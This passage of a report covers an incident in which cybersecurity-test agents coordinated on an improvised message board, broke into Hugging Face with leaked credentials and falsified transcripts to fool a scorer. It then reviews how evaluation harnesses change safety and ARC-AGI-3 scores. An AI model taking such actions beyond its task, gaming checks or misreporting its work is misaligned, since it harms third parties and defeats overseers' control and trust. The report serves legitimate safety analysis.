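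Some tasks had no solution because the weakness named in the instructions didn't give an attacker a way to reach the flag. The test's developers hadn't intended this, and they estimate that it affects 30–40% of the tasks. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Relative to their numbers, the unsolved tasks came up about 47 times as often as the rest. This may be partly because an agent with an unsolvable task keeps working while others finish. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the discussion when they were allowed to reason for longer.

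### From a request for help to a division of labour

All the agents could install software from a shared internal service. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task noticed that others were using the same service and left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, the total had passed 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and colleagues sorted them with text-matching rules. Of the items they could classify, about half were shared information or ideas, a quarter were questions, and only about 5% were mainly about coordination.

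About ten hours after the first message, an agent with the same task but a much larger budget arrived, and the founder of the message board handed over its notes. The newcomer became the most important coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. (With such a small sample, the true share could be anywhere from about a sixth to almost half.)

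Even so, it was not an orchestrator, because other agents made about 90% of the assignments and any agent on the board could read the results. The arrangement was more like designs in which agents publish their findings to a shared store, except that some of these agents also assigned work to others.

The agents made up rules as they went. An agent could claim ownership of a shared file, ask the others to hold off, or veto a proposal. When a file disappeared and its owner didn't answer, an agent with a copy announced a countdown, waited for objections and restored the file. The owner later thanked it. Another agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, heard nothing and went ahead. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 published cryptographic keys for signing their messages. At least one agent then acted on a signed message without checking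 the signature.

Some agents also risked their own tasks to help the others, running experiments that could crash their environment or spoil their result and posting what they learned. The coordinator told certain agents to recruit volunteers who were near the end of their budgets. One recruiter pressed a hesitant agent, telling it that it had no score left to lose and that its experiment would save hundreds of others. The agent appears to have run the experiment.

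Wijk and colleagues describe this as altruism towards peers, and the agents' reasoning often supports that. Several volunteers gave up less than it seems, though, because they believed they had already disqualified themselves. One with a large budget left called its sacrifice "rational" for that reason. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment cancelled its own shortly before submitting because it decided that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit.

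### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Within hours, agents on the message board had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and submitting it would have earned them a passing score. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had obtained the flag by an unintended route. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI never ran, as far as Wijk and colleagues know. Nearly all of them ran on the same model and relied on the same paper, so their agreement that the check existed was no better evidence than a majority vote among copies of one agent.

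The agents were trying to work out how the scorer worked from the records of earlier test runs, some of which were on Hugging Face. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day agents got into parts of the company's systems, and soon most of the message board was about the attack. The investigators had a model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and classify their motives, with more than one motive possible per agent.

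| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or the records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining credentials or infrastructure for shared use | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment | 25 |
| Getting the program they had to attack reset | 25 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

The model classified about 60% of the agents as mainly wanting to understand the scorer, and about 30% as mainly wanting solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI gives a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying to find the solutions online, and Fortune (2026) had reported much the same in July. The two accounts differ less than the percentages suggest, because most agents mentioned both aims. The investigators warn that they didn't check the classifications carefully and that the two motives are hard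 to tell apart. Still, the investigators' account fits the circumstances better, because the agents already had a way to produce the flags and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets at Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. They don't seem to have found anything that would help them deceive the scorer. Early on 12 July, many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

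### Agents that held back

Roughly 500 of the 1,200 agents never joined the attack, but many of them weren't active when it took place, so not all of them can be counted as refusing. Of the 533 agents that used the message board during the main phase, over 90% joined. At most about 50 did not, and some of those may have been busy with something else.

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to delete or restart any of Hugging Face's machines. A third, which could send email from a system the group had broken into, asked on the message board whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset to request access. The agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people into giving access), and the third agent dropped the idea.

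Many others wrote that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

No agent told a human. A search of all the transcripts found only between three and six in which an agent considered it. Some decided that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it. A tool for contacting staff would give agents a way to report, but none of these agents had looked for one, so they might not have used it.

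### The four patterns without a designer

All four of Ng's patterns appear in these events. The agents used tools, including a software installation service that they adapted to communicate with each other. The coordinator planned by dividing the problem of deceiving the scorer into several approaches and assigning agents to each. When the agents found no link between Hugging Face and the programs used in the test, the coordinator lost interest in the attack.

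Reflection spread from single agents to the group. Agents repeated one another's experiments, reported failures and corrected false alarms. When some thought they had found the cause of unexplained restarts, others posted counterexamples and the theory lost support. In Reflexion, a critique helps the same agent on its next attempt, whereas a critique on the message board could help later agents long after its author had shut down.

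OpenAI's developers had supplied the loop and a set of tools, but no multi-agent harness for these tasks. The models collaborated on their own, and had learned some of the necessary behaviour before the test began. OpenAI trains them to share work through an official collaboration tool, and later found that in rare cases they had learned during training to use improvised channels even when the tool was turned off. Training then rewarded the habit. In one training run behind the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as passing on data, rose sharply. The model had also been in training while an earlier message board was in use.

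### What the group could do that one agent could not

Wijk and colleagues think that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached several of the group's milestones alone. Nobody has tested this by giving one agent the group's combined budget, and Anthropic's research system showed that much of a team's advantage can come from extra tokens.

In one case, though, the advantage clearly didn't come from the budget. The harness shuts an agent down when it submits its answer, so an agent working alone can't learn anything from the scoring that follows. Agents on the message board found a way to get some information about the scoring to those still running. The first attempts showed only that some process had looked at the answer. A later volunteer, with help from at least half a dozen others, revealed part of the command that started the scorer.

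A group can also learn from an experiment that destroys the agent running it, whereas the lesson would be lost if that agent were working alone. One agent tried to force a restart, promised to report back and sent no further messages. Within ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

Speed was another advantage. Individual agents made the main breakthroughs, but each breakthrough spread quickly to other agents. After one agent confirmed the first way into Hugging Face's systems, the share of active agents taking part in the attack rose rapidly from about 20% to over 90%.

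Ending every run would not have been enough to contain the group, because its files remained available to later agents. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents running on another unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the shared service.

### Warnings before the attack

As Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported, OpenAI missed several signs of trouble and failed to act on others. The company's own chronology includes these:

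- On 12 May an agent in training left a message asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found such notes and began to answer them.
- On 26 May agents reached the internet through the shared service. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the service as an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
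- On 4 July the agents overloaded the service. Staff found that they had gained administrator control of it, took it offline and rebuilt it.
- On 7 July OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. The agents had a new message board the next day.

OpenAI didn't notice the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. After Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, OpenAI got in touch as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, eight days after agents first got into Hugging Face's systems, an alert led OpenAI to investigate, and it connected the alert to the breach the next day.

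A supervisor could therefore have seen the group forming and stopped it two weeks before the attack. In early July the staff treated the problem mainly as a faulty service and repaired the fault. According to OpenAI, the leaders of incident response didn't yet understand how important the communication between agents was.

OpenAI believes that the monitoring it has since introduced, which covers agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But the alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and when staff received an alert on 27 June, they correctly identified the cause and let the test continue.

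### What the test would have measured

ExploitGym scores each agent on its own task. It would have counted an agent as a skilled attacker for submitting a flag obtained by the group's shortcut, and failed an agent that coordinated hundreds of others but never submitted a flag. OpenAI could not have learned anything from either result about the attack on Hugging Face, or about how well the model could break into software by itself.

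The message board also made the average result less reliable. Evaluators launch many runs because the average of many independent attempts is more reliable than a single one, but these runs were no longer independent. If the correlation among the 1,200 agents was only 0.1, a figure chosen for illustration, the same formula as for correlated votes shows that their average was about as reliable as that of ten independent runs.

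Testing agents separately can't reveal group behaviour, and a test with a small group may miss it too. Suppose, for illustration, that one agent in 10,000 would start a message board. The chance of seeing this at least once is about 1% in a test with 100 agents and about 95% in a test with 30,000. Founders seem to have been rare in the attack, since OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and one of them set up the board that 1,200 used. Most of the other users only had to find the board and be willing to join, so a more practical test might place a message from a supposed peer where an agent will find it and record how the agent responds.

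### Transcripts that agents had falsified

At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsified tool calls, where the transcript doesn't correctly show what the agent ran or what came back. The agents wanted to persuade the scorer that they had obtained their flags legitimately, and their reasoning rarely mentioned hiding anything from people. All the falsifications Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. They looked for larger ones and found none, but a well-made falsification would be harder to detect, so the true share may be higher.

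OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The investigators found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a different record from those transcripts.

This weakens the case that tool calls are a reliable place to supervise an agent. A log helps only if it shows what actually ran, so the harness has to keep it somewhere the agent can't reach. The agents also tried to remove earlier entries from their transcripts, but the investigators found no sign that this had worked by 13 July.

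The written reasoning was more trustworthy. The investigators looked for attempts to mislead the scorer through it and found none, and agents often wrote openly there about faking their tool calls. Reading the reasoning would have exposed these agents, though it might not expose agents that expected somebody to read it.

### The limits of six days on site

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. During the first two visits, they worked with up to 285 transcripts selected by OpenAI, which they later learned covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. They discovered the successful falsifications on the third visit, when they had a nearly complete set of transcripts. If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, its report would have missed these falsifications.

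Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. The agreed period formally began on 26 June, but almost all their data came from that week. The investigators didn't examine how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how much damage the agents did. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* stresses that METR's review was brief, limited to set questions and not a full search for the root cause.

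OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators say that, apart from the redactions they mention, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They acknowledge that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in the future, but they stand by their findings.

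The investigators couldn't read everything themselves because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, although it was one of the two models involved in the attack. It made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. The investigators can't rule out that it misled them.

The investigators have good evidence of which agents took part and what they wrote, because they could trace 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that sent them. The figures on motives are much less certain, because they depend on Sol's reading of the agents' reasoning.

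### An outlier or a warning

OpenAI describes the incident as an "outlier scenario" in which impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents happened to coincide. It has some evidence for this. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and harness it uses for customers could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. An automatic reviewer OpenAI offers to customers would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions it checked. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) accepts that the agents had "gone rogue" but points out that they never copied their own parameters out of OpenAI's infrastructure.

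The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI takes the incident more seriously as a sign of what may come. Its *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, from September 2026, calls the incident one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of one way that people could lose control of AI. The panel doesn't estimate how likely such a loss of control is, and it cautions that stopping these agents does not show that people will be able to control more capable ones.

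Cotra goes further, in a personal assessment that she doesn't attribute to METR or her fellow investigators. She writes that the incident feels more than halfway from the reward hacking known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. There is no scale for measuring "halfway", so the comparison mainly conveys how alarmed she is. She expects that within another six months, leading agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, though she isn't predicting a takeover in that time. She argues more specifically that these agents made little effort to hide from people because they were concentrating on the scorer, and that agents with a different focus could leave far less evidence.

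The test conditions explain much of the agents' behaviour, since impossible tasks gave them a reason to look for another route and the missing safeguards left them free to take it. But they don't explain why agents that recognised the attack as out of bounds went ahead with it. The combination also seems less rare than "outlier" suggests. Message boards had been appearing in training since May, agents on another model picked up the group's work on 19 July, and in September OpenAI paused some of its work after yet another research model had reached the internet. Impossible tasks are also common outside tests, such as when an employee asks her assistant for a meeting room on a day when every room is taken.

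OpenAI's hundredfold reduction is encouraging, but it measures how often a model compromises infrastructure under different instructions. It doesn't show what the same model would do if it found messages from hundreds of other agents that had already begun an attack.

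## Testing one model in several harnesses: what the scores then measure

OpenAI achieved its hundredfold reduction on ExploitGym by changing the instructions and the harness without changing the model. If a harness can make that much difference, a safety score may depend on the harness as well as the model. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave the same models the same questions in four arrangements to measure how much their scores changed. He first posted the study in March 2026, and the October version analyses 60,112 answers.

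### Four ways to ask the same question

The arrangements differ in how many calls the model gets and in what each call contains:

- In a direct call, the model receives one question and answers it once.
- The ReAct harness runs the usual loop of thoughts and tool calls for up to five rounds, with a calculator, a scratchpad and a search through the text of the question as its tools.
- In the multi-agent harness, a second copy of the model with its own prompt checks the answer for bias, flattery, factual errors and danger, and the first copy may then revise it once. Despite the name, this is close to Ng's reflection pattern.
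- Map-reduce divides the task. One call breaks the question into sub-questions, and several workers each answer one of them without seeing the original. A last call, which does see the original, merges their answers.

The six models, in the versions available in February 2026, were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2.

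Gringras used four benchmarks. BBQ tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes, TruthfulQA tests whether it repeats common misconceptions, and the sycophancy test checks whether it agrees with an opinion the user has stated. These three are multiple-choice, so a program can read the chosen letter. The fourth combines XSTest and OR-Bench, which mix dangerous requests with requests that only sound dangerous. A model should refuse the first kind and help with the second, and another language model judges whether it did.

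The full design comes to 62,808 answers. Gringras removed 2,696 of them, including 2,000 sycophancy answers that came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro.

### One extra unsafe answer in fourteen

| Arrangement | Safe answers | Change in percentage points (95% interval) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct call | 75.9% | | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 (−1.2 to −0.2) | 0.96 |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.2) | 0.95 |
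| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 (−8.1 to −6.4) | 0.64 |

Map-reduce cut the odds of a safe answer, meaning the number of safe answers for each unsafe one, by 36%. This describes the same result as the 7.3-point drop, which amounts to one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. The raw percentages give a 31% cut in the odds, while the 36% figure comes from a regression that also accounts for the model and the benchmark. Before collecting the data, Gringras decided to treat differences of up to two points as negligible, and the effects of ReAct and the multi-agent harness are both within that margin.

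Individual models changed much more than the averages suggest. Under map-reduce, Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion on 32.2% of the sycophancy questions, down from 49.0%, while Llama 4 rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. The average change across the five models with usable data was only 0.4 points.

The small multi-agent effect is also an average of gains and losses. Some BBQ passages don't contain the answer, and the correct choice is then that nobody can tell. The critic raised accuracy on these passages from 96.8% to 98.6%, but lowered it from 84.9% to 67.9% on passages that do contain the answer. A critic looking for bias apparently makes the model less likely to name a person, even when the passage identifies one.

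A further experiment supports this explanation. Gringras gave models the same number of review calls and changed only the reviewers' instructions. Forceful instructions to look for bias reduced BBQ accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 to 22 points, while forceful instructions to look for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA scores in all six. So even a complete diagram of which component calls which would omit the prompts, which also affect scores.

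Gringras also calculates that the harness explains 0.5% of the variation in outcomes and the benchmark 15.1%. A harness can matter even though the first figure is so small. Each outcome is either safe or unsafe, so most of the variation lies between individual answers, and even an effect of one in 14 explains very little of it.

### Missing answer options

Map-reduce also changed the questions. Gringras traced 150 questions through the harness and found lettered answer options in 75 of them, but only eight of the 423 sub-questions sent to workers contained any. Most workers therefore answered an open question, and the last call had to turn their replies into a choice among options the workers had not been given.

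To find out how much the form of a question matters, he gave each of five models the full text of 220 questions, both with and without answer options.

| Benchmark | With options | Without options | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge, not safety) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

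The question format even changes which model looks best. GPT-5.2 was the most resistant to flattery when questions came with answer options, and Opus 4.6 was the most resistant when they didn't. But the scoring differed too, since a program read the letters and a language model judged the open answers. A lenient judge would also have raised the scores on open questions, so the table's scores reflect the question format and scoring method as well as the models' behaviour.

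A more direct test gave the workers their options back. On 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions, the five models together gave 854 safe answers when called directly, 681 under map-reduce, and 784 under map-reduce with the options restored. Restoring the options recovered about 60% of the loss, so the missing options seem to account for more than half of the apparent decline in safety on these two benchmarks. Llama 4 recovered nothing, while the other four models recovered between 40% (GPT-5.2) and 91% (Opus) of their losses. Gringras cautions that the restored version also told the workers to consider the options, so he can't attribute the whole recovery to the presence of the options.

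Removing the answer options raised scores in one experiment and lowered them in the other. In the first, the model had the whole question and could give any reasonable answer in its own words. In the second, which used map-reduce, the workers saw only fragments, and the final answer still had to match one of the original options. The results of the two experiments therefore can't be subtracted from each other.

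A company that splits its customers' questions in this way will still get worse answers, whatever the cause of the 7.3-point drop. But that figure applies to one implementation of map-reduce. In a small trial with DeepSeek on 50 BBQ questions, Gringras's version lowered accuracy by 28 points. A version in LangChain, a widely used toolkit, gave its workers the original question and lowered accuracy by four points.

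### Answers and actions

All four benchmarks score a piece of text. A biased answer can do harm, but no agent in Gringras's tests could take an action such as deleting a database. His ReAct agent had no access to anything outside the question and called a tool in only about a quarter of its runs. ReAct's tiny effect therefore shows that writing out thoughts before answering barely changed the answers. It isn't evidence that a model with a shell and an internet connection is as safe as one without them.

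Actions also depend on things a single question leaves out. Replit's agent could state the code freeze it had broken, and many agents in the Hugging Face attack wrote that the attack was outside their task before joining it. Both might have scored well on a questionnaire about code freezes or stolen credentials. Gringras cites earlier work in which none of 16 models scored above 60% on a safety benchmark built for agents. He describes the properties he measured as proxies and does not settle whether tests for deception or dangerous knowledge are equally sensitive to the form of a question.

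He also discloses that he built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models, which is a further reason for caution. With Opus excluded, map-reduce still lowers the safety score by 5.6 points.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra on one day

Harnesses can change measured ability even more than measured safety. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so an agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares the number of actions the agent needs with a human baseline. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness.

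The harnesses differ mainly in what information they keep for the model. The Standard harness keeps only the notes Astra chooses to write for itself. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, and when the conversation gets too long, it replaces the older part with a condensed version (compaction).

OpenAI had complained about this in July. According to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra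 later produced results in the same direction.

The two headline scores also come from different settings for how long the model reasons. ARC Prize's full results allow a fairer comparison:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, the harness accounts for about 36 points. Even with no reasoning, Astra scored higher in the Provider Adapter than it did at maximum effort in the Standard harness. In the Standard harness, it also scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning. ARC Prize doesn't explain this result, but Astra may have put more into the notes it could keep when it wasn't reasoning.

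The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same simple interface, so it is better for comparing models. The Provider Adapter is closer to how OpenAI runs Astra for customers. Neither produces the one true score, but comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison between Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter and Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness spread widely, including through TNW's own coverage. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still about eight times Sol's score.

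If evaluators had tested Astra for a dangerous ability using only the Standard harness, they might have cleared a model that could easily do the harmful task with a better memory. The better harness, the Provider Adapter, also leaves evaluators less to read, because ARC Prize can see Astra's notes but not the reasoning that the adapter preserves.

### Why studies disagree about the size of harness effects

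Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the model. In one of their examples, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro when all used the same harness. Moving one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, to Anthropic's harness raised its score by 9.5 points, from 45.9% to 55.4%.

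Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, reached the opposite conclusion from a much larger experiment. They ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, each in a common harness and in its developer's own, with three attempts per task. After allowing for the difficulty of each benchmark, the range across models was 5.2 times the range across harnesses. (The ratio comes from this large run, not from Harbor-Index, the set of 82 hard tasks that Shi and colleagues selected afterwards.)

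The two results are compatible. In Shi and colleagues' study, scores differed by 8.7 points between harnesses, close to the 9.5 points in the SWE-bench Pro example. But they differed by 45 points between models, which ranged from GPT-5 nano, a small, cheap model, to Claude Opus 4.6. A harness effect of nine points looks minor next to that gap, but it can decide the order of leading models that are nearly equal. This is why Zhang and colleagues restrict their claim to models of similar ability. The effects in their examples are probably larger than typical, since some were published because a new harness had done well.

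Large effects seem most likely where a harness keeps information from the model or adds a tool it would otherwise lack. Map-reduce removed the answer options, and the Standard harness for ARC-AGI-3 removed the model's earlier reasoning. In both cases the model needed what was removed. Two mature coding harnesses both give the model the full task, a shell and the results of its commands, so there is little reason to expect a large gap between them.

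Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three mature open-source harnesses on 50 programming tasks and found that success rates differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses. But the harnesses failed in different ways with both models. Goose tended to stop when stuck, OpenHands more often submitted work that failed the tests, and OpenCode tended to run out of time. A supervisor would need to check OpenHands' finished work more closely, even though its success rate was the same as OpenCode's.

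Vats and Golev report that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, but this figure is hard to trust. In their data, Goose used well under 1,000 tokens per turn with either model, which is very little for a program that has to send the task, the tool descriptions and the history with each call. They acknowledge that the harnesses count tokens differently, which may explain much of the difference.

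### Noise from few tasks and few attempts

Fifty tasks are too few to detect small differences. If an agent's true success rate is 50%, its measured score has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.07,

or about seven points. Three equally good harnesses with independent results would differ by about 12 points on average between best and worst, through chance alone. Using the same tasks for all three reduces this, since some tasks are easy or hard in any harness. Even so, Vats and Golev's interval for their largest gap runs from 0 to 18 points. Their study can't distinguish harnesses that are equally good from harnesses with a difference worth caring about.

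They also ran each combination of model, harness and task only once, so they can't separate a harness's effect from ordinary variation between runs. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models in three harnesses, with three attempts per question. GAIA tests general assistant work, such as finding facts online and reading files. The largest gap between harnesses was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, while GPT-5.5's gaps were 4 and 6 points.

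The 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a software fault. If those runs are counted as failures, the gap is 14 points. Starace's ReAct harness also had a web browser where the other two had a search tool, so some of the difference may come from the tools. Noise also tends to widen the gap between the best and worst of three scores, because that gap can't be negative. The results didn't support Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on their harness.

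*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measures how similarly two harnesses rank the same models. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of using websites, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents reproduce published research. These figures don't measure how much a harness raises scores, since adding ten points to every model's score would leave the ranking unchanged. Two harnesses with the same average score could also rank the models quite differently.

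The estimates are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses. The interval around 0.151 runs from 0.004 to 0.577. The data also included few repeated runs, so Hardy and colleagues couldn't separate chance variation between runs from a real interaction between task, model and harness.

Their formula shows why a longer test may not help. Let σ²_M be the variance of lasting differences between models, σ²_MT the variance from models suiting particular tasks, and σ²_MH the variance from models suiting particular harnesses. With n_T tasks, n_H harnesses and remaining variance σ²_e, the reliability of a model ranking is

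σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MT / n_T + σ²_MH / n_H + σ²_e / (n_T n_H)).

Adding tasks reduces the second and fourth terms of the denominator but not the third. If σ²_M and σ²_MH are equal, reliability can't exceed 0.5 with one harness, even with unlimited tasks. The limit rises to 0.67 with two harnesses and 0.8 with four. In Hardy and colleagues' data, unlimited tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.10.

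Faulty tasks cause scoring errors that repeating runs or adding harnesses cannot remove. Shi and colleagues had people inspect the hardest tasks, and the reviewers rejected about a third as broken. One rejected task required specific log messages that the instructions never mentioned, so a correct solution would fail.

### What a test report has to state

A reader can interpret an agent's score only if the report gives enough detail to show what produced it. The studies suggest a minimum:

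- the exact model version, confirmed from the records, and its reasoning effort;
- the harness, including prompts, tools, what it keeps in the context, and limits on turns and time;
- the form of the questions and the scoring rule, since even a time horizon can depend on how METR counts cheating;
- the number of tasks and attempts, with a margin of error;
- the treatment of failed or unreadable runs;
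- the tokens, cost and time used;
- a record of what each call received, kept where agents can't falsify it, as some did in the Hugging Face attack.

The treatment of failed runs can affect scores considerably. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's safety score by 14.7 points when Gringras counted unreadable answers as unsafe and by 10.7 when he left them out. The choice of scorer matters just as much. In an earlier version of his study, Gringras detected refusals by searching for keywords, and DeepSeek appeared to have become 14.2 points worse on one measure. With a language model as judge, it had become 3.6 points better.

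A report should also say whether its conclusion is about a model or a complete system. Zhang and colleagues recommend comparing models either by using one harness for all of them or by varying models and harnesses together and reporting the effect of each. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now covers both of its harnesses. For a product, the relevant harness is the one customers will use.

Gringras would go further and require developers to test any model meant for agents in at least one harness that breaks up the task, as map-reduce does. This would reveal fragile models, but his trial with LangChain suggests that a poor result might not predict much about a product whose harness keeps the task whole. His recommendation to check which instructions reach the last worker seems more useful, because it examines the actual product and takes little effort.

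### From a tested model to a product

Suppose a model does well on a safety test in which it answers questions in a chat, and a company then uses it in the room-booking assistant. Even if the test was accurate, it didn't measure whether the assistant would cancel the wrong meeting, act on a planted note in its memory or fail to pass the employee's rules on to other agents.

Tests of actions have the same limitation, though to a lesser degree. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new evaluation, informed by the Hugging Face incident, that tests whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI says Sol ran without its production safeguards, so the 48% doesn't describe the version customers use. Astra's result likewise applies to the tasks and harness in that test, and a customer who adds a message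 board, a long memory or new credentials changes those conditions.

Nobody can test every combination. Six models and four harnesses, each with and without memory and with and without other agents, already make 96 combinations. But a company can test the combination it intends to sell and repeat the test when it changes the model, prompts or tools. Hardy and colleagues' results give this approach some support. When they ranked fixed pairs of model and harness by task success, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994, compared with 0.148 to 0.841 when they ranked models alone.
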